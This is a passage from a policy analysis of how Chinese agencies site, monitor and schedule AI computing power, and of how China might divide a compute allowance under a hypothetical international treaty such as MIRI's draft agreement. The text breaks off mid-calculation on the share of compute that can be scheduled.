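# How China Distributes Computing Power, and How It Might Divide a Treaty-Limited Allowance

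## Computing power, the agencies that steer it, and what a treaty would limit

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to perform calculations. Chinese officials call it *suanli* and treat it much like electricity or rail freight, as an input that the state should plan, build ahead of demand and move to where it is needed. Over roughly the past five years, central ministries, provinces and cities have acquired tools to steer it. They decide where large data centres may go, run platforms that monitor and schedule computing centres, direct state telecom operators to build capacity, subsidise firms that rent it, and press buyers to install Chinese chips.

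If governments ever agreed to cap AI compute, China would have a national allowance, and someone in China would have to decide how much of it went to Alibaba, to a state laboratory or to a computing centre in Guizhou. No such agreement exists, so any account of how China would divide its allowance is inference from how Beijing steers compute today and how it has divided other limits, such as those on energy use and carbon emissions.

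### What the chips do, and why China is short of them

AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips specialised for the multiplications that neural networks need, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chinese statisticians count them as "intelligent computing power", separately from ordinary servers and supercomputers. Computing power is usually measured in PFLOPS (10^15 calculations per second) or EFLOPS (10^18). A figure in either unit means little without the numerical precision, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones. To compare different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak rate by that of an H100 at a comparable precision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define one H100e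 as 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

A rate is not yet an amount of work. The work that goes into one model is a total, counted in FLOP (calculations, with no "per second"), and it comes from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved × seconds

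Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s doing 8-bit calculations at half their peak rate would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over a day.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same accelerators can usually do both, but training needs faster connections between them, because thousands of chips work on one problem and keep exchanging results. Inference breaks up more easily into separate jobs. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors could use this difference, since with the algorithms of 2025, chips on low-bandwidth cables can still serve users but cannot do much training. The difference also affects how compute can be distributed. Ten cities with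 1,000 accelerators each may together answer as many queries as one site with 10,000, but they are a poor substitute for it in training a large model.

China's shortage of computing power starts with US export controls. Since October 2022, the US has barred sales to Chinese buyers of the best accelerators and much of the machinery for making them. Chinese firms cannot easily fill the gap because so few companies make the essential parts and equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML has never delivered one to China. Chinese chipmakers do produce accelerators, but in limited numbers and with older equipment.

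In November 2026 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times). He said the Chinese had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". Bessent had a policy to defend, so the last judgement deserves some caution. But if Chinese firms order few of the chips that Washington allows, Beijing seems to be choosing part of the scarcity in order to build a domestic industry.

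Nobody outside China, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows exactly how short of computing power the country is. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a range wide enough to make any agreed baseline unreliable. Chinese firms also rent accelerators abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026.

### Who decides what

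No Chinese ministry allocates compute as such. Several bodies each hold a piece of the process, and the pieces differ in kind.

| Body | Main lever | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Money and permits | Which regions may concentrate large data centres; central investment funds; energy targets and the energy review of the biggest projects |
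| National Data Administration (NDA), under the NDRC since 2023 | Networks | Design and rules of the state project to connect, monitor and schedule computing centres |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Permits and networks | Licences to sell data-centre and cloud services; technical standards; industrial policy for chips |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Permits | Registration of AI services for the public; security reviews of equipment in critical systems |
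| Ministry of Science and Technology | Money | Research programmes, and support for laboratories and supercomputing centres |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | Money, as shareholder | Investment priorities and performance targets of centrally owned firms, including the three big telecom operators |
| Provinces and cities | Money and permits | Land, most project approvals, local computing centres, subsidies for rented compute |

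A firm that wants to open a large AI data centre deals with most of these bodies in turn. The city finds the land, the province (or, for the biggest projects, the NDRC) reviews the energy use, and MIIT licenses the sale of capacity to outsiders. If the firm then offers a chatbot to the public, the internet regulator has to register it. Officials can block a project, delay it or make it cheaper, but nobody grants the firm a quantity of compute. Under a treaty allowance, officials would have to set an amount for each holder and defend it against the other holders' claims.

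Authority over chip purchases is the least clearly divided. The NDRC, MIIT, the internet regulator and the commerce ministry have all helped decide whether firms may buy Nvidia products, mostly through guidance to individual companies and seldom through published rules. Outsiders can therefore see purchases rise or fall but cannot tell which office caused the change.

The NDA has the most direct responsibility for the computing network, but it ranks below a full ministry, while by administrative convention a province ranks level with one. The NDA can write standards and publish plans, but it needs the backing of the NDRC or the State Council (the cabinet) to make a reluctant province comply. The state-asset commission can tell China Mobile or China Telecom to build, but it has no shareholder's authority over Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Communist Party commissions rank above all these bodies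 and can settle disputes among them, and they would probably decide something as sensitive as a national compute split.

### Three things a cap could count

The word "cap" covers arrangements that would land on China's agencies in very different ways, depending on what the treaty counted.

A cap on chips held limits the total stock in China, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Every chip Tencent holds counts against the national allowance and leaves less for other holders. If negotiators set the allowance below what the country already owns, some holders must switch off or give up equipment, and the state has to decide which holders do so.

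A cap on new chips limits a flow, the total that all buyers add in a year, and leaves existing equipment where it is. It eventually limits the stock too, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If a country could add 100,000 H100e a year and each chip stayed in use for four years (both figures are invented for the example), its stock would settle at 400,000 H100e. Until then, the cap favors early buyers, who keep their existing chips while newcomers compete for the yearly addition. China gets new chips from imports and domestic factories, so its government would also have to decide how to divide the allowance between the two.

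Because few factories make advanced chips, inspectors would find new production easier to monitor than existing chips. Scher and colleagues nevertheless reject monitoring only new production. They argue that old chips can also train a model, and that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

A cap on the size of a training run requires each run to stay under a ceiling T but doesn't limit the total across runs. If Alibaba trains a model just below the ceiling, DeepSeek may still do the same. The cluster of 10,000 H100e from the earlier example could complete about 300 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year without reducing what anyone else may train. Such a rule can severely constrain frontier firms, but it gives Beijing nothing to divide. Only the first two forms of limit create a national total in which a larger share for one Chinese holder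 leaves less for the others. Negotiators could add such a total to a run limit, for example by capping each country's yearly training FLOP. Holders' shares would then have to fit within it, as under a stock cap.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

MIRI's draft treaty is the most useful example because Scher and colleagues wrote out its articles, with definitions and thresholds, and added commentary on each. They call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

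The treaty's top body is an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and initially has two members, the United States and China. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the thresholds. Each Council member can veto those changes. China would therefore help write and enforce the limits on equal terms with the United States.

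The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance notice, disclosure of the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because many powerful models have public parameters and can't be recalled. The ban would have immediately ruled out training runs of a size that China was already doing. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. The Technical Body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

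Under the treaty, any group of connected or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) may operate only in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors monitor. The threshold follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of its larger clusters that lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

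The articles on training, chip consolidation, production and chip use set no ceiling on how many chips a country may own and no formula for dividing up such a ceiling. The appendices on first steps, staged introduction, and finding and consolidating chips don't either. The closest provision is a paragraph in the production article that lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made in a year. Scher and colleagues want that option so that no country can build up capacity and then break out of the agreement. The limit would apply to new production rather than existing holdings, and they leave open how the Council would divide it among countries or within them.

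Owners, including private companies, would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could stay in place once they have the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a smaller number of secure facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The timetable would cover clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything else over the limit by the second year.

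The draft would not give Beijing an allowance to divide, but it would still force choices about who in China gets to use computing power. Someone would have to choose which facilities receive the small clusters. Many of those clusters presumably belong to universities, start-ups and city governments, which would then depend on the new host for access. If inspectors could not verify how a site used its chips, the operator would have to power them down. In a dispute, the Executive Council could require a country to give up hardware without specifying which owner would lose it. Slow inspections could also make approvals scarce. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would then form a queue, and whoever set its order would in effect be allocating computing power.

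Under a treaty of this type, physical transfers of chips, including domestic ones, would need 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, though approval is presumed for sales and transfers within a member country. Renting out time on chips that stay in place does not count as a transfer. These rules would make it easier for a Chinese government to redistribute compute through scheduling and subsidised access, for which China already has institutions, than by moving the hardware.

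### Where the talks stand

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach such a treaty. The second stage of their sequence includes secure channels between American and Chinese AI officials and confidential yearly disclosures of data-centre locations and capacities. The third includes negotiations over training limits and chip consolidation. By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel, but there was no sign of the disclosures.

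The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, an agreement that Scher and colleagues treat as a base to build on. The present round of talks began in May 2026, the month of President Trump's state visit to Beijing, when China confirmed plans for a formal exchange on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session took place in September, as part of the two countries' eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade negotiators handled AI on the Chinese side, but the commerce ministry has little control over domestic compute.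 If limits ever came up in these talks, the NDRC and MIIT would have to join before anyone could make commitments about data centres in places such as Inner Mongolia.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and, in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the White House account as similar except in vocabulary. The Americans prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term.

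Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government broadcaster, that before setting up an incident channel, each country would need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. He said the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and gave the example of an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites. In mid-November The Straits Times still described the hotline as an idea that the leaders would try to advance.

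They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The closest thing to a first-hand Chinese record is the account by the state news agency Xinhua, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to that account, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI always to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks contained that agreement, so the claim rests on his account. In their reported remarks, neither Xi nor Bessent mentioned a limit on compute or announced that the incident channel had opened. The presidents expected to meet again in December, at the Group of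 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Neither Washington nor Beijing is sponsoring a cap on computing power. At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

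On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowing of AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Asked about the essay two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both reactions. Beijing was rejecting a slowdown combined with chip restrictions, but commentators have read this as a rejection of any slowdown. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, which does not commit China to anything, and he did not say whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries equally.

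For now, compute is something the United States withholds from China. Global Times reported on 19 November that China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the American rules of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that if Washington wants Chinese cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI while it restricts China's access to the chips, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to consist of. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask the same about a cap on compute, and the answer would depend a good deal on whether the cap froze the American lead in chips or allowed China to catch up to a common limit.

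## East Data, West Computing: deciding where data centres are built

Most of China's AI companies are in the east, and much of its cheap land, wind and sunshine is in the west. East Data, West Computing (*dongshu xisuan*) is the state programme for building data centres where power is cheap and sending them computing work from the coast. It is modelled on older schemes that carry water from south to north, and gas and electricity from west to east.

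*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, traces the name "East Data, West Computing" to an NDRC document of March 2020 and a pilot that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu. The NDRC set out the design in May 2021 in its implementation plan for computing hubs (*全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*), issued with the internet regulator, MIIT and the energy administration. The agencies chose eight regions as hubs and wanted a few clusters inside them, where large data centres would stand close together and share power lines and cables. China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022) reported that the government had approved all eight hubs and ten clusters by February 2022. The government formally launched the programme that month.

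| Hub | Clusters | Capacity reported for 2024, in EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 (cluster) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | no figure |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | 50.6 (cluster) |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 15 (Sichuan province) and 3 (Chongqing) |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 (province) |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 |
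| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 (cluster) |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 (region) |

The capacities come from a Chinese trade outlet cited by Hanso, and not all of them are comparable with the national total. Even without the Yangtze River Delta, they add up to 278 EFLOPS, more than the 268 EFLOPS that the NDA reported for the whole country in September 2024. The national figure is for 32-bit calculations, while Ningxia's is for 16-bit. Some of the others are probably 16-bit too, which would inflate them relative to the national figure.

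In December 2023 five agencies added a target for the hubs to account for more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the programme and pairs it with a national network to connect the sites, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

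### What a builder has to satisfy

The first step is to designate clusters for data centres, but the designations are less binding than they look. Under the 2021 plan, the four hubs around big cities could start with at most two clusters each and the other four with one, though these limits applied only "in principle". Local officials then wrote entry standards for their clusters. In July 2024, the NDRC used stronger language in its action plan for low-carbon data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*). It called the national layout a "rigid constraint", but in the same sentence it asked only that large new data centres go to the clusters as a priority.

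Provinces decide how strongly to steer data centres towards particular locations. In Inner Mongolia, data centres of 3,000 or more standard racks should "in principle" be built in Horinger, according to the regional government office's 2024 measures to support the cluster there (*关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见*). Officials enforce this through "window guidance", meaning informal instructions to individual firms. A firm that builds elsewhere breaks no law but loses access to support policies.

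ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has built data centres both inside and outside the eight hubs. Its cloud brand, Volcano Engine, has a project in Horinger, inside a hub, whose first phase provides 100 megawatts (MW) for racks, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). A company under the same brand is also expanding a computing centre in Datong, in Shanxi province, which is outside the hubs. The city's environment bureau approved a high-voltage connection for the second phase in its *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025). The two working transformers could carry close to 300 MW. The approval covers only the power link, but ByteDance could hardly have put a site of that size in Shanxi if the layout were strictly binding.

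Data centre projects must pass an energy-saving review. Under the 2024 plan, reviewers examine how a project will use electricity and how much of it will be renewable, and inspectors are to punish builders who break the rules or fake their energy savings. AI computing centres that belong to the state's national layout go through the review faster.

In crowded eastern cities, new data centres must pass the review and also share a fixed quantity of energy. In 2021 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission invited applications for a first batch of about 30,000 racks at 6 kW each, or some 180 MW in total. Experts checked the proposals against the city's guidelines, and the commission published the winners in a notice on energy quotas for new data centres, *关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (2021). The first five on the list each received 3,000 racks and 18 MW. A year later the commission described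 the principle as meeting necessary demand with the smallest possible total. Beijing's data centre plan for 2021–2023, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）*, also limited total volume and called for closing outdated centres.

Shanghai's procedure comes closer than anything else in the programme to dividing a treaty allowance. Officials started with a fixed total and more than one applicant, and ended with a list of named winners. But they were rationing electricity for buildings, so a winner could use its 18 MW to run whatever chips it could get. Shanghai's whole batch was also less than twice the size of ByteDance's first phase in Horinger.

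The efficiency limit is also firm. It is based on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The NDRC set a maximum of 1.2 for data-centre projects in the hubs and 1.25 for other large new ones, to apply by the end of 2025. A data centre with 100 MW of servers draws 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and 150 MW at 1.5. PUE measures the building and its cooling, so a data centre full of inefficient old chips can still pass. The plan does require efficient servers, and it asks for steady improvement in energy use per unit of computing but sets no numerical target for it. Enforcement continues in 2026, with Shanghai's energy inspections covering computing facilities above 800 racks under the commission's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

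Officials also look at whether existing data centres are full. Rack utilisation is the share of installed racks in use, and the NDRC wanted it to reach at least 60 per cent nationally by the end of 2025. If a city's data centres have been open for a year and are less than half full overall, the city should "in principle" plan no new clusters or large projects. Hanso cites a May 2025 report by the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association that put rack use in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei at only 34 to 41 per cent. Applied literally, the rule might have stopped large projects in all three. Yet Qingyang had 13 data centres under construction by January 2026, according to *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026). The racks may have filled up by then, or officials may not apply the rule to national hubs.

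Zhongwei has tried a more direct remedy for empty halls. It rewards builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment.

Cheap electricity attracts data centres to the west. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta, according to a manager at China Mobile's computing centre in the region, quoted by Global Times. He has computing capacity to sell, so he may have an interest in making the region look cheap. If his figures are right, a data centre drawing a constant 100 MW would save roughly 380 to 410 million yuan ($55 to 60 million) a year by operating in Inner Mongolia instead of those eastern areas.

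New data centres in the hubs were also supposed to get over 80 per cent of their power from renewable sources by the end of 2025. To help, state power companies are running lines straight from wind and solar farms to the clusters. In May 2026 one company connected a 500 MW solar station to a computing park in Zhongwei. People's Daily reports an expected output of 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, which averages about 110 MW. That is roughly what one large data centre uses, though the centre would need wind power at night.

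The state's part in the arrangement is to provide network links, since a cheap site is of little use if data cannot reach it. In its 2021 plan, the state promised direct high-speed connections between clusters and major cities. Five years later, the east-west fibre was struggling to keep up with the new capacity, according to *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026), a report from Xinwen Lianbo, state television's main news programme. Telecom operators are now laying backbone cables with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation along high-speed railways.

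A builder therefore faces strict limits on energy and efficiency, a looser rule on location and a weak rule on empty racks. Much of the reason to build in the west comes from cheap power and better cables.

### Which work can move west

The planners sorted work by latency, the delay before data arrives. Under the 2021 plan, data centres inside cities serve uses that need a one-way delay of at most about 10 milliseconds, such as high-frequency trading, connected vehicles and virtual reality. Clusters are allowed a delay of 20 milliseconds, which is short enough for video calls, telemedicine and industrial control. The clusters in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia were to concentrate on work that doesn't need a quick response, mainly background processing, offline analysis and backup.

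Distance alone is less of an obstacle than these categories suggest. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds would cover 4,000 kilometres of straight cable. Much of the delay comes from switching equipment and detours. According to Hanso, data leaving Qingyang for the coast has gone west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an. Even so, Huanqiu's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023) reported official figures that put the one-way delay between hubs below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022.

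AI does not fit the old categories well. Training can easily be done in the west if the whole run stays on one site, because the engineers can work from anywhere. In 2021, planners listed AI inference as a time-sensitive use, alongside video calls. That still makes sense for steering a vehicle, but a person who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice an extra 20 milliseconds. Hu and Ma report that firms now run inference as well as training in Qingyang.

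The volume of data can matter more than the delay. Hanso notes that a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some tasks is 75 per cent of the total bill. Such a line takes about three months to carry a petabyte (a million gigabytes). A company that trains a model can send its data west once and get back a comparatively small file, but one that analyses new video from thousands of cameras every day has to keep paying for the line, and may be better off paying for expensive electricity in Shanghai. At these prices, the power saving from putting a 100 MW data centre in the west would pay for about 200 such lines, while for a small customer with an occasional job, one line may wipe out the saving.

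### Whether demand has followed the buildings

The data centres are certainly being built. People's Daily reported that Qingyang had no large server halls in 2021 and more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2025, and it expected over 200,000 by the end of 2026. The provincial government's target for 2026 was 150,000. Global Times reported that Inner Mongolia had 315,000 PFLOPS in May 2026, of which 297,000 was intelligent computing power, about one-seventh of the national total. The region's figure for 2024 was 50,600 PFLOPS. More than 30 data centres are going up within three kilometres of one another in Horinger, so a sixfold rise in under two years is possible, but a switch from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones could account for part of it.

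The best-known result is that the eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of China's intelligent computing power by the end of March 2026, according to People's Daily. But three of the hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta. In 2023, Huanqiu reported, about 80 per cent of the data centres in use were already in or near the big, developed cities. The hubs could therefore have a high share even if very little computing power had moved west. The regional figures are stronger evidence of a move. Inner Mongolia and Qingyang, which have few AI companies of their own, now have around a fifth of the national total between them.

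Customers have mostly stayed in the east even as computing capacity has moved west. Xinwen Lianbo reports that most of the roughly one thousand AI companies behind the surge in demand are in eastern China. Qingyang counts more than 500 digital firms, but that figure does not show how many moved there and how many only registered an office or rented racks.

The second sense is where customers' jobs run. In 2022 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities* raised the concern that technology firms would prefer to process data close to their users on the coast. Some evidence supported this three years later. The Beijing association found that many western centres stored data and did little computing, and Chinese analysts joked about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". That evidence predates much of the recent building, and the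 growth of AI has since created more of the work that suits the west, which needs a lot of computing but can tolerate delay. Big owners can also run their own jobs there without finding a customer. So some demand has probably moved in this second sense. Measuring it would require the share of eastern customers' computing that runs on western chips, but the capacity figures count only what builders have installed.

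Governments in western China noticed early that they could host the machines without getting the business. In 2022, Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, proposed that eastern and inland cities share the tax revenue and the credit for economic output (Yang Jie and He Yupu, 2022, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*). The NDRC's 2024 plan encourages "computing enclaves", in which an eastern and a western region pair up. Chongqing's 2026 plan for an energy and computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, calls for companies to help build a base with at least 10,000 accelerators in Xinjiang, outside the eight hubs, to supply Chongqing with computing power.

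None of these rules determines who may use a chip once it is running. Local officials approve the land and power supply for a ByteDance data hall in Horinger, but ByteDance decides whether the accelerators train its next model or serve paying customers. A start-up in the same city gains no claim on them. Inner Mongolia "encourages" firms to connect their capacity to the cluster's shared services, but they can decline.

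Under a treaty cap, the siting programme would probably help Beijing more with inspections than with dividing its allowance. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would move small clusters of chips into fewer, monitored facilities, and the hubs have the buildings and power lines to house them. Dividing the allowance by location would be much harder to defend. Inner Mongolia could claim about a seventh of it for machines, many of which belong to companies based elsewhere, and Chongqing and Xinjiang could both claim the same accelerators.

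## The national network: monitoring, scheduling and trading compute

The siting rules leave every chip with its owner. The central government is trying to open some of that capacity to others through the national integrated computing power network. A company in Shanghai could then use idle accelerators in Ningxia without buying any or knowing who owns them. The network sends data and jobs to machines that stay where they are. Officials often compare it to a power grid, but as People's Daily explained, it differs in this respect because a grid moves electricity.

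Official announcements tend not to distinguish between monitoring, scheduling and trading. Monitoring shows how much capacity a computing centre has and how busy it is. Scheduling sends an outside job to the centre and runs it there. Trading sets a price and transfers the payment. A centre can take part in one without the others, and NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), written with the NDA and MIIT, list compute monitoring and compute scheduling separately. The distinction would be important under a treaty allowance, because a government can monitor a chip without having any say over who uses it.

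### How a job reaches a distant chip

A hospital group might want to adapt an open model, such as one of DeepSeek's, to its own records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) regard such a group as the network's natural customer in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. The job might need a few dozen cards (boards that each carry an accelerator) for three days, too little to justify buying a cluster. This example assumes 64 cards for 72 hours, or 4,608 card-hours.

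Sellers have to register before a customer, such as a hospital, comes to buy compute. The official construction plan for the network's nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out the procedure. A computing centre signs up with a regional service centre, receives a unique identifier and files it with a national node. The identifier encodes the owner, industry, location, type and specification of the equipment.

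The hospital then submits its request, and the service centre's software searches for suitable chips and network lines. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that operators need to route jobs by urgency, budget and chip type. The hospital's training job isn't urgent, so it can wait for a cheap slot in the west.

To match a job to a site, a scheduler needs to know how many chips of each type the site has. In the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, the scheduler takes a job from a queue, works out how many chips each part of it needs and looks for sites that have them. If no site fits, the job waits for the next round. Their sample inventory lists a site with 16 servers that have eight Nvidia A100s each and 10 servers that have eight Huawei Ascend 910Bs each. The site has 208 chips in total, but a customer who needs 150 A100s can't use it because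 only 128 of them are A100s.

Next, the scheduler copies the training data and model files to the chosen site and reserves a network path. If the hospital's records total one terabyte, a one-gigabit-per-second line carries them in a little over two hours, so distance hardly affects this job. The scheduler also picks a software package and settings that fit the site's chips. The site's own management system runs the job, a meter records the use, and the hospital pays. If the scheduler has split the job between two owners, the owners need a way to divide the fee.

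People's Daily Online's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) reports that a healthcare company in Beijing ran an AI job on machines in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, while buying and maintaining servers typically costs more than 2 million yuan. This comparison overstates the saving, because a firm that buys servers can still use them after the job ends. Renting machines for 200 jobs of that size would also cost 2 million yuan. A fairer comparison would be with the price of running the same job on rented chips in Beijing.

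### Overlapping platforms

At least three ministries or agencies back a national platform, and each describes its own in similar terms.

The NDA's platform has the widest coverage. Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, hosts a test system for monitoring and scheduling, with live data on computing centres across the country. The system spans the ten clusters of East Data, West Computing and some centres outside the hubs.

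MIIT's national computing power platform links provincial platforms and works more like a marketplace. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that central and local governments, state-owned firms and private investors jointly founded the platform. The first ten provinces joined in August 2025. They included heavy users such as Shanghai and Jiangsu, as well as Ningxia, Qinghai and Xinjiang, which have surplus energy. Guangdong, one of the biggest users, was due to follow. The organisers aimed to connect 20 provinces by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028.

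The nodes where the hospital's sellers registered belong to another MIIT scheme, which has one national node with regional and industry nodes under it. By mid-2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Local companies and public institutions run each regional node's marketplace, while local telecom regulators build the identifier registry and safety monitoring themselves. The regional nodes report to the national one. The regulators could keep the registry running even if a treaty shut down the marketplace.

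The science ministry has its own network, the supercomputing internet, which began with the state's scientific computing centres. Its "core node" in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, opened in July 2026 and can offer outside users more than 100,000 AI cards, according to Global Times (2026), citing the Securities Times. The node is also meant to coordinate and dispatch computing resources nationally, which is roughly what the NDA wants its own platform to do.

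| Platform | Backer | Who runs it | Reported size | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform | NDA | Hosted by Pengcheng Laboratory | 1.37 million PFLOPS monitored in March 2026 | Probably expected of centres in the ten clusters |
| National computing power platform | MIIT | Venture of governments, state firms and private investors | Over 100 providers and 1,000 business users in July 2025 | Planned for all provinces; providers sign up |
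| Interconnection nodes | MIIT | Local firms and institutions, with telecom regulators | 17 regional nodes approved by mid-2026 | Providers must register to sell through a node |
| Supercomputing internet | Science ministry | Core node in Zhengzhou | Over 100,000 cards on offer in July 2026 | Apparently voluntary |

The same accelerators may well appear on several platforms, so adding these figures together could count them more than once. The platforms' backers also compete to write the technical rules. MIIT's action plan for connecting compute, *算力互联互通行动计划*, proposes to bring the supercomputing internet, local schedulers and company platforms up to common standards. People's Daily reported that a data standards committee has issued nine technical documents of its own for the computing network. A centre in Gansu might have to satisfy both sets of rules.

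None of the platforms seems to have the legal power to make a private owner accept an outside job. MIIT's action plan describes the effort as market-led, with a push from government, and provides for rules on both joining and leaving the network. The plan covers "public" compute, which apparently means capacity that owners offer to outside customers. It does not seem to cover a cluster that a company such as Tencent might keep for its own models. The plan's goal for 2026 was to connect the public capacity of the leading computing companies, and its goal for 2028 is to connect nearly all such capacity nationwide.

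Provinces have less freedom than companies, because the central government expects all of them to connect on its timetable. Centres in the official clusters probably also find it hard to refuse monitoring, because they depend on the same authorities for land, power and energy reviews. The NDA could hardly have achieved such wide coverage if many had refused.

### Seeing 72 per cent, scheduling 7 per cent

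At the end of 2025 China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing power, according to the NDA's annual report on digital development. The national test platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS, as Global Times (2026) reported from the same document. The schedulable share is therefore:

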